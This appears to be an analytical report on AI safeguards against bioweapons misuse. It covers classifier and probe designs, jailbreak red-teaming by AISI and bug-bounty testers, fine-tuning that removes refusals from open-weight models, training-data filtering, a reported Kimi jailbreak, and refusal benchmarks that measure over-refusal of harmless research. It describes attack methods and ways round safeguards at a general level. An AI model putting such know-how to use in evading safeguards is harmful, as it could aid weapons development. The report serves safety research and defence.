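In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the request, then reads the answer alongside it. This made the system harder to break but increased the computation the classifiers needed by half, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

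They made up for the added computation by splitting the screening into two stages. A small classifier that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first stage can flag exchanges readily because a false alarm there leads to another check, not a refusal. In their first version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. OpenAI used a related design, in which a fast classifier first determines whether a conversation is about biology.

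The last change was to replace the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple formula that reads the internal activity of the model being guarded. At each token, the probe multiplies the numbers in Claude's internal layers by a set of learned weights and adds them up to get a score for harmfulness. Claude has to compute those numbers anyway to write its answer, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues smooth the score over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. If the smoothed score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two:

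final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The separate classifier and the probe work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes. The classifier uses the text itself, while the probe uses Claude's internal representation of it.

Cunningham and colleagues counted each design's "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

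| Design | Computing cost, relative to the original | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Final design, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

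The clearest gain is that the classifiers need less computing. According to Anthropic, the final system uses about 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the early 2025 version. A company is much more likely to keep a safeguard running on all its traffic when the safeguard uses so little computing.

Anthropic also says the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the original paper to 0.05%. In the table, the researchers' own implementation of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, and compared with that, the final design cut refusals by about a third.

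The evidence that the final system is more robust is suggestive but limited. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. These counts are small enough that chance could explain the difference. If the original and final designs were equally easy to break, and each query had the same chance of revealing a flaw, the final design would still have at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found across both designs about 15% of the time. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the payments and questions changed between some rounds.

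Test results also depend on who does the testing. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage version without a probe. However, Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert attackers outside the programme found some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### The layers behind the classifiers

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3, a standard that requires protections "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic interpreted this as requiring it to identify the most likely ways a model could help someone obtain a weapon and put significant obstacles in front of those. It did not claim that nobody could break the classifiers, and it has several other measures to catch jailbreaks that get through or limit how long they work.

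- **Offline monitoring:** slower, more powerful classifiers look for jailbreaks in conversations after they have happened.
- **Bug bounty:** Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. At the top rate, a skilled tester who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour.
- **Threat intelligence:** outside firms search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access credentials.
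- **Rapid repair:** Anthropic expected to fix many flaws by adjusting the classifiers within one to ten days, and to need weeks or months for more fundamental ones.
- **Exemptions:** vetted organisations whose legitimate work the classifiers would block can use Claude without them.

Anthropic tested rapid repair on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier testing. It took attacks from the first half of that testing, had a language model write many variations of them, and retrained the classifier on the results. Attacks from the second half then succeeded 0.53% of the time, down from 11%. Retraining took less than an hour and evaluation another hour or two, though deploying the new classifier could take days. Retraining also raised false positives on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

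Anthropic had another reason to think that a jailbreak would not be a disaster. It gave 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring a dangerous virus. Eight had only the internet, eight also had a Claude model without safeguards, and eight had a guarded model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both other groups. The group with the jailbroken model did about as well as the internet-only group, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems.

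With eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbroken model. The gap between the jailbroken and unguarded models is stronger evidence that this jailbreak made Claude's answers much worse, but Anthropic warned against assuming the same of other jailbreaks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports that warning. The team tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and found that the weakest model lost an average of 33.1% of its score on science tests, while the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, lost only 7.7%. They recommended that safety cases stop assuming that jailbreaks make a model much less capable.

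### What ASL-3 leaves out

ASL-3 is based on the assumption that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It provides less assurance against someone who needs only a few answers, because a jailbreak that works on one or two questions might be enough for them. It also provides less assurance against approaches to weapons that Anthropic had not focused on. The classifiers are also meant to block these uses, but Anthropic did not claim strong assurance that they would.

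Anthropic's main estimate depends heavily on this assumption. It was that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The share of attackers who get through could be much higher or much lower than that 10% to 20%. If each day had an independent one-in-ten chance of such a jailbreak being available, a person who checked every day for a month would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. The guardrail would then do little more than delay someone who could collect everything in a single session, but it would be a serious obstacle for someone who had to keep coming back with new problems.

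Anthropic recognised this uncertainty. It thought a novice might get a detailed plan quickly and carry it out without further help, but considered sustained advice far more useful to someone with months to spend. The laboratory trial with 153 novices gives this some support, since most of them had practical problems that no initial plan would have prevented.

### Turning attack effort into risk

Anthropic argued mostly in words because it thought nobody could yet quantify the risk with confidence. In the same month, Clymer and colleagues, including several AISI researchers, published their worked example of how a company might try to do so. In the example, a hypothetical developer wants to show that a model with safeguards keeps the expected harm from novices below a fixed threshold.

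The developer first hires a red team to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and records how many answers each member gets per hour spent evading the safeguards. Constant bans would interrupt this work, so in the main test the developer only tells members when they would have lost their accounts and adds a time penalty. The developer bases the penalty on how long a separate team takes to get around identity checks and open a new account.

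The yearly risk is then:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function p(t) is the chance of success for someone who works for time t, and f(t) describes how long different people are willing to keep going. The integral averages the chance of success over all these people. The developer calculates R with the guarded model and again with no model, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

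Safeguards enter the calculation by making everything take longer. If a novice makes Q requests a day and needs time E(r) to get r requests past the safeguards, then:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a novice needs 100 answers and can use five a day. With an unguarded model, this takes 20 days. If getting the answers past the safeguards adds 60 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success on day 80. If 60% of people who try would persist for 20 days but only 10% for 80, the safeguards cut the number who get that far to a sixth.

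Clymer and colleagues used the same model to estimate how quickly a company has to repair a broken safeguard. They simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to rise above the threshold, because the novices still had long projects to finish. The developer in their example promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month, which leaves a margin of two months.

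That margin depends on the chosen settings and on some doubtful assumptions. The simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't tempt more people to try. It also covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend. The three months are available because the projects themselves are slow, so a more capable model that sped them up would presumably leave less time for repairs. Clymer and colleagues leave attacks that need only a few answers as an open problem, since no company could respond quickly enough.

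The method's main benefit may be that it makes a company state its assumptions. "Testers needed 50 hours" can sound reassuring or alarming, depending on the reader. To use that figure in the calculation, a company has to say how long attackers will persist, how much time the model saves them and how fast the company can repair a flaw. Other people can then dispute each number.

### Forty times the effort, and still broken

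AISI's testing offers the best outside evidence that safeguards improved. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get a universal jailbreak for biological misuse working on the earlier model, using a publicly known weakness. Jailbreaking the later model took more than seven hours and a new, complex attack. AISI calls this a roughly 40-fold increase in effort and expects a novice would take far longer.

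Once found, the two attacks got the models to comply with 98% and 89% of harmful requests, respectively. AISI also reports that the universal jailbreaks it has found in every system produce forbidden information almost as accurate as a comparable unguarded model would give. This seems inconsistent with Anthropic's hope that jailbreaks would usually make the answers worse. The likely explanation is that AISI's experts are better at jailbreaking than most bounty hunters.

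Two models can't establish a trend, and AISI found that progress was very uneven. One company's recent model took about 30 minutes to break, while another company's took five hours for the same kind of biological request. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much work each company puts into its defences. In a public competition covering many kinds of misuse, a model's score on a hard science test explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack, so greater capability does not by itself make a model safe from jailbreaks.

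This unevenness limits what any one company's classifiers can achieve. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reported in its *AI Security Leaderboard* in August 2026 that safeguards still varied greatly between companies, and that a person blocked by one model could try others until one helped. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models are still useful because they delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available.

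Some companies have made it easier for outsiders to find their weaknesses. OpenAI wanted to find flaws it could fix, so from May 2025 it gave AISI's testers prototypes of its biological safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and access to the written reasoning of its monitoring models. A real attacker would have none of this, so AISI's times may understate how much work a real attack would take.

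### Looking across many requests

In February 2026 AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against the classifiers of both Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI took months to develop the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help, so few novices could do the same. Both companies had built defences against the attack before AISI published the paper.

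AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would stop attacks of this kind, because a classifier that checks each exchange separately doesn't take an attacker's earlier attempts into account. It recommends that companies also monitor traffic in batches for suspicious patterns across many requests. AISI ran its attack from accounts exempt from bans. OpenAI would probably have closed an ordinary account after so many blocked requests.

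Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, says the company had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring, one of the layers that might spot such patterns, because the results had not been actionable enough. Offline monitoring does not necessarily involve comparing requests with each other, and the public version of the report leaves out some of Anthropic's safeguards for security reasons, so the gap may be smaller than it seems. The choice is still awkward, because outside testers were recommending more after-the-fact monitoring at about the same time.

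### Anthropic's own assessment

The *Risk Report* also checks the estimate from May 2025 against nine months of experience. In that time, Anthropic had learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak for its ASL-3 classifiers, though it had allowed for there being one on one day in every five to ten. More than 100 people a month had been looking for one through the bug bounty, which by then paid up to $45,000. Anthropic's threat intelligence firms had found none in private forums either, though the company admits they may not have got into the right ones.

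Repairs had gone less well. Testers had privately reported several jailbreaks, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent. It said the jailbreaks "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", but not how long. The kind of argument that Clymer and colleagues set out depends on quick repairs.

Meanwhile, exemptions had come to let more people bypass the classifiers. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users also had them. Anthropic was also willing to serve people with US security clearances on isolated government networks without requiring classifiers. In November 2025 it had switched to exempting individual employees of large organisations who needed it, rather than whole organisations. It considered misuse of an exemption unlikely but "not implausible".

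Anthropic concluded that highly effective public jailbreaks were rare and that its models' contribution to the risk of a catastrophe with known chemical or biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". The conclusion about public jailbreaks has reasonable support, because they are fairly easy to notice and Anthropic was paying people to look for them. The risk estimate also depends on how many attackers find jailbreaks and keep them secret, which can't be measured with a bug bounty because it covers only the jailbreaks people report.

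## Open-weight models and the limits of outer safeguards, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's classifiers, monitoring and account bans run on servers that Anthropic controls. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. It can include a safety classifier with the download, but whoever runs the model can often remove it, as AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) points out. The largest open models need far more computing power than a home computer has, so many people use them through hosting companies. A host could add its own classifier, but users who dislike it can switch to another host or rent hardware and run the model themselves.

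Open-weight models are released with refusal training, but a little fine-tuning removes it. A novice may not even have to do this, because people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. In the earlier calculation, L, the share of attackers who get usable help, could therefore be close to 1. The limit on the danger would then be U, the uplift, which depends on what the model knows and how hard it is to teach it the rest.

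### OpenAI attacks its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company tried to determine before the release whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, or for hacking. It also tried to determine whether releasing that model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

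Companies had usually estimated the risk of an open release by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI saw a key flaw in this method, because it tests only the version that the company releases. They assumed that the refusals would fail and imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI played this attacker itself, using its best training methods. It cut the refusal rate to nearly zero without making the model less capable, then trained the model to do as well as possible on biology tasks while using a web browser.

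The results show how much ability a refusal can hide. The released model scored zero on long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer them. The fine-tuned model beat the experts' score of roughly 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had given it extra training to address that weakness.

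OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a non-refusing version of its closed model o3 and with three open-weight Chinese models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. On most of OpenAI's tests, at least one other open model already matched or nearly matched the original gpt-oss. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after this fine-tuning, and the company released it.

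This is a much more thorough inability argument than the trials of 2024 could support. OpenAI removed the refusals, added tools and tried hard to bring out any dangerous ability, as Clymer and colleagues had recommended.

But the margin of safety looks thin. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, but that August it gave the High label to GPT-5, which was about as capable. So the fine-tuned gpt-oss was probably close to the level at which OpenAI was no longer confident about its closed models. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledged that larger training sets or better software around the model might have brought out more ability. If someone later finds such an improvement, OpenAI can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

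The answer to the second question was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model and the comparison therefore understates what attackers could do with the others. The reasoning behind the question is less reassuring, because each company can justify adding a little more capability by pointing to the open models already available. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of such releases could take open models to High or beyond without any single release making a clear difference. They also thought that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. The developer of a closed model at that level can still argue that its safeguards limit the risk, but an open model has few safeguards to support that argument.

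### Leaving the knowledge out

If refusals are too easy to remove, a developer can filter dangerous material out of the pre-training data to try to keep the model from learning it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text.

Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms that often appear in papers on dual-use biology. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. The second stage, a small classifier trained partly on expert-labelled documents, sorted the flagged documents into those to keep and those to remove. In their strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the first stage flagged, about 8% of the main training text. The two-stage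 filter needed less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with a public set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

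The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on those subjects, over as many as 10,000 training steps. Earlier defences, which developers add after pre-training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as the best of these. They were also unaffected by fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly defeated a rival defence called circuit breaking. That method scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful subjects, but the knowledge apparently remains in the model.

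How thoroughly developers filter training data seems to matter. OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Halving the data on a subject probably still leaves a model plenty to learn from.

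O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering by training models on deliberately false biology. This brought no clear improvement and often increased the filtered models' scores. They suspected that the false documents taught the models enough biology vocabulary to guess better.

### What filtering cannot stop

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered the questions well. Circuit breaking made models bad at using the supplied text, so it and filtering work better together. But none of the defences, even combined, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the text.

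This weakness matters because models now routinely search the web. O'Brien and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a model adds little when it does so, since the person could run the same search. The evidence on novices makes that doubtful. In the computer study published in February 2026, models may have helped people largely by finding and summarising scientific information. A filtered model with a search tool might still help in this way if the information is public and the model can understand it.

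The same weakness is useful to a company with a closed model. It could filter dangerous knowledge out of the model, keep that knowledge in a separate database, and give the model access to the database only when it is working for a trusted user. Other users who got past the refusals with a jailbreak would then get less of that knowledge from the model.

The experiments were limited to models much weaker than the best open models, and to tests of factual knowledge, not of the ability to guide somebody through laboratory work. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology the filter left in. Several large developers say they filter their training data, but as of August 2025 O'Brien and colleagues knew of none that had published precise details of what it removed or how well the removal worked.

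### The price of putting it back

The University of Oxford's (2025) announcement of the findings quoted Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after attempts at further training. The paper is more careful, acknowledging that 10,000 training steps is not a lot in absolute terms and that anyone able to run 100 could almost certainly run thousands.

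Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing data filtering through fine-tuning costs about $50. O'Brien's team had needed about 17 hours on two specialised chips for four fine-tuning runs, so one full run takes roughly ten chip-hours. Filtering is therefore far more expensive to undo than refusals, which Qi and colleagues had largely removed from GPT-3.5 Turbo for under 20 cents, but $50 will not stop anyone with a serious plan. As with refusals, once one person has paid to remove the safeguard, they can share the resulting model with others.

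The estimate leaves out the cost of the data, which O'Brien and colleagues thought could be the real obstacle. The harmless research material they used, together with its tests, had cost more than $200,000 to create, and they expected hazardous material to be harder to assemble. If they are right, the protection that filtering gives a model depends largely on how hard the missing information is to obtain elsewhere.

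Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, studied a case where most of that information is public. Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and biologists use them to predict how proteins behave. Developers usually release the models' weights. The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, leaving virus proteins out of the training data for some versions.

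Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving virus proteins but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on virus proteins widened as the models grew, so scaling did not undo the effect of filtering. When the researchers scaled up a filtered model, its predictions of the effects of mutations in virus proteins improved only 36% as much as an unfiltered model's (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). For other proteins, they improved 99% as much.

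The models lost this protection when the researchers fine-tuned them on the missing proteins. Even the largest model recovered almost all of its lost performance for $47 to $79 of computing. The fine-tuning used less than 0.5% as many tokens as the original training. Separately, the AI company Scale and several research groups reported that harmful knowledge may persist in Evo 2, a filtered biological model, and that common techniques can recover it.

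Larger models might eventually be easier to defend, because recovery cost more in them. Between the two largest sizes in the AISI study, the cost rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If that continued, retraining a model 1,000 times the size of the largest would cost about $50,000 to $80,000, still well within the budget that OpenAI assumed for its imagined attacker. This is a very long extrapolation from small protein models, which may be a poor guide to chatbots.

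Neither study measured anyone's ability to cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues tested one family of models, trained each version once and didn't look for cheaper attacks. Their results are enough to reject filtering as a complete defence. But models that had not seen a particular family of viruses did not pick up the missing skill from other families, so restricting access to a small amount of especially dangerous data might be a better defence. It could limit many future models at once, if governments and laboratories did it before the data became public.

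### Kimi and the limits of a repair

Developers of open models still rely partly on refusals. On 29 September 2026, the BBC reported that the security-testing company Mindgard had found in July that a jailbreak got two models from the Chinese company Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to explain how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations (Vallance, 2026, *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*). Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that "once the jailbreak works it will talk about any topic" and would even suggest other harmful topics.

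Moonshot began an internal review. It told the BBC that it welcomed outside input as a way to build safer AI and was discussing the findings with Mindgard.

The case is good evidence that one jailbreak could get a model to answer questions on many forbidden subjects. It is much weaker evidence that the answers were dangerous, because the BBC's account includes no measure of whether they were accurate or would have helped a novice more than a search engine. Similar jailbreaks have also worked on closed models. Mindgard sells security testing, so it benefits when people worry about findings like these.

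Anthropic can respond by retraining a classifier and applying it to everyone who uses Claude. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot, by contrast, had planned to publish the weights of its flagship Kimi K3 by 27 July so that other organisations could host and alter the model. Once people have their own copy, a repair protects only those who use Moonshot's service or choose to install the new version, and nobody planning an attack would install it. An attacker with the weights also doesn't need Mindgard's jailbreak, since fine-tuning would get past the model's refusals too.

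Moonshot has since tried filtering, but for hacking rather than biology. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and said it had removed hacking-related material from the training data and exercises while keeping general programming skills. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company did not want its open models to advance the frontier of hacking ability. This goal resembles the second question OpenAI asked about gpt-oss, and it has the same weakness if every developer measures itself against a frontier that keeps moving.

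### Copying a model without its guardrails

Open models can also gain abilities from closed ones through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic argues that distillation copies a model's abilities but not its safeguards.

The claim makes sense for outer safeguards. A classifier is separate software and a ban is a company's decision, so neither appears in the answers that the new model learns from. Refusals can carry over, but only if the copier keeps examples of them in the training data. A copier who wants a useful product has a reason to remove most of them.

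A copier can't train on detailed weapons answers that Claude declines to write or that classifiers block. The copy may still acquire Claude's general skill at reasoning, reading papers and solving laboratory problems, and combine it with knowledge from its own pre-training. The danger depends on what each model contributes. Distillation can also make a model safer. O'Brien and colleagues describe a small experiment in which other researchers used distillation with filtered data to produce models that lacked an unwanted ability. A copier can also train new refusals into the copy, though these would be as easy to remove as any others.

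Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells access to Claude and could lose customers to a cheaper model trained on Claude's answers, so it would want to stop distillation even if biology posed no risk. That is a reason to ask for evidence about particular models, such as how a copy and its original compare on hazardous biology with their safeguards removed. Anthropic's interest does not affect the general point that outer safeguards do not pass from one model to another.

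### How far behind are open models?

In its most recent estimate, from July 2026, AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly found that Kimi K3 also trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

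These figures may not apply to biology. Hacking depends heavily on writing code and using software tools, while help with a biological weapon depends more on specialised knowledge and advice about physical work. Developers may also filter one subject and not the other, as Moonshot did.

Evidence on how far open models trail closed ones in biology is thin. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and a fine-tuned version of its gpt-oss matched o3 on SecureBio's tests in August, about four months later. That comparison covers one pair of models from one company, and the fine-tuning relied on OpenAI's own training methods. *Asking open models about molecular biology*, a researcher's blog post from September 2026, describes giving several models a harmless question about preparing clinical samples. The molecular biologist who wrote the question graded Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model at 85%, and Anthropic's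 Claude Opus 5 at 75%. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question and one grader can't establish that open models have caught up, but the result suggests that a general gap of several months may not appear on every biology task.

### What a few months are worth

If a blocked user can turn to an open model, the value of a closed model's guardrails depends on how much less help the open one gives. Let U(t) be the uplift from the best closed model at time t, and suppose that open models trail it by D months. An open model then gives the uplift that closed models gave D months ago. Even a perfect guardrail on the closed model can prevent no more than:

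N × [U(t) − U(t − D)] extra attacks per year

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 200 serious attempts a year, that everyone uses the most helpful model they can get, and that the best closed model adds 0.01 to each attempt's chance of success. Without any guardrails, there would be two extra successful attacks a year. Suppose also that this uplift doubles every six months.

| Open models' lag | Extra attacks per year with perfect closed guardrails | Share prevented |
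|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 0.63 | 69% |
| 7 months | 0.89 | 55% |
| 4 months | 1.26 | 37% |

On these assumptions, guardrails on closed models are useful, but open models limit how much danger they can prevent. Once a guardrail stops nearly everyone, making it ten times harder to break hardly changes the total danger, because what remains comes from open models. If uplift stopped growing, open models would catch up, and guardrails on closed models would eventually prevent nothing.

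The calculation probably understates the guardrails' value in one way, because it assumes that everyone refused by a closed model finds a good open one and uses it well. A novice might give up or choose badly. But some people do switch. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that a reseller serving virologists had built a system that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them, which shows how easily a determined user can get around one company's guardrails. Restricting a user to a weaker model can still make a difference. Anthropic also described a researcher whose work on a dangerous virus had been limited by its classifiers to its weakest models, and it judged that those models gave limited help. It did not accuse the scientists in either case of intending harm.

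AISI's argument that strong safeguards buy time therefore seems right, as long as somebody uses the time. Governments can use tests of closed models to anticipate what open models may be able to do within the year. Wallace and colleagues wanted broader investment in technology that makes society more resilient to biological threats, and Maiwald and colleagues suggested controls on the data needed to retrain models for dangerous tasks. Such measures can take years, but AISI's latest estimate of the gap between closed and open models, which covers hacking, is four to seven months.

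## What refusal tests found, February to July 2026

How much a person gains by switching models after a refusal depends on which questions each model refuses. In mid-2026, several groups asked many models the same questions and counted the refusals. The resulting percentages are easy to compare, but they don't measure how well guardrails serve their purpose, which is to keep useful help from attackers.

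### Ranking models by how often they refuse

*RefusalBench* has 141 prompts about designing and analysing proteins, in 47 matched sets of three. Each set keeps the task the same and changes only the protein. The harmless version uses a human protein, the borderline version uses one from a fairly dangerous germ, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. A model that refuses only the dual-use version is responding to the risk rather than the type of task. In May 2026 the researchers gave every prompt to each of 19 models five times.

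Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. By that measure Kimi was the most cautious model in the test, but it also refused 91.5% of the harmless prompts. The researchers therefore calculated a second score, Youden's J:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses either everything or nothing scores 0. The last column of the table covers a separate set of 15 openly harmful requests with no research purpose.

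| Model | All 141 prompts refused | Harmless refused | Dual-use refused | J | Openly harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96% |
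| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 1.3% |

xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best J but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 23 more prompts than Opus 4.6, and 21 of those were harmless. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so on this test the extra refusals hindered researchers without improving safety.

J is a better guide than the raw rate, but it depends on which prompts a model ought to refuse. The dual-use prompts all have a legitimate research purpose. For example, designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin could be a step towards a treatment. If models should refuse these prompts as well as the openly harmful ones, Gemini's J is 0.13, one of the worst in the table. If the public should get help with dual-use research and models should refuse only the openly harmful requests, Gemini's J rises to 0.92, one of the best and close to Grok's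 0.97, while Opus 4.7's stays at 0.23.

Counting refusals also misses partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial, hedged answers to 64.3% of the dual-use prompts, and nine of the 18 leading models gave such answers to at least a tenth of them while refusing fewer than half. The researchers did not check how much harm these partial answers could do. Such an answer could be anything from general background to a full set of instructions with a warning at the top.

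Refusal rates can also depend on the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. When the researchers changed these instructions in a smaller test, refusal rates moved by 27 to 87 percentage points in three models from companies other than Anthropic, mostly when the instructions told the model to refuse if in doubt. In two Claude models, they moved by no more than 7 points. Safety policy was the stated reason for 99.8% of the Claude refusals, which suggests that Anthropic's classifiers, which sit around the model as a filter, produced many of them. The Claude results may therefore reflect those classifiers more than the model's refusal training.

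### Dangerous questions and harmless ones

SecureBio relied on expert judgement to decide what models should refuse. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 prompts written by 15 specialists with PhDs. The specialists agreed that models should refuse 398 of them when a member of the public asks, and should answer the other 144. The researchers put each prompt to 52 models ten times.

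The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the dangerous prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most. The best open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, though most of those it refused were close to dangerous subjects.

Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything in RefusalBench, but in this test it refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous prompts and almost none of the harmless ones. The two tests asked different kinds of questions and may have reached Kimi through hosts with different filters, so it's hard to say which difference explains the gap. Either way, saying that Kimi refuses 95% of biology questions would have been misleading, especially since Mindgard jailbroke it in July.

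Some of the low scores may be deliberate, because Anthropic concentrates its protections on the models it considers most capable of helping. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1% of the dangerous prompts and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%, far below the company's stronger models. If a weaker model can't give meaningful help, its refusals matter little, but refusal tests don't measure that capability. Sonnet 4's help had some value in Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, where people using a version without safeguards outscored those with only the internet.

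An average refusal rate can also mislead, because a model can refuse about 95% of dangerous questions and still answer almost every question on one topic. Marshall and colleagues found such a topic, which they left unnamed for safety. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it, and it accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious models answered.

The researchers also repeated the test on four models on 2 July, weeks after the first run, and three of the models' scores had changed a lot.

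| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, first run | Dangerous prompts refused, 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

In the first run, none of Gemini's refusals came from the software around the model, but by July nearly all of them did. Gemini's answers to harmless prompts barely changed, which is good evidence that this kind of safeguard can block more of the dangerous questions without blocking much else. But GPT-5.5's score changed within weeks, so a company that had cited the earlier score in a safety case would have been wrong, and its customers would have had no easy way to find out.

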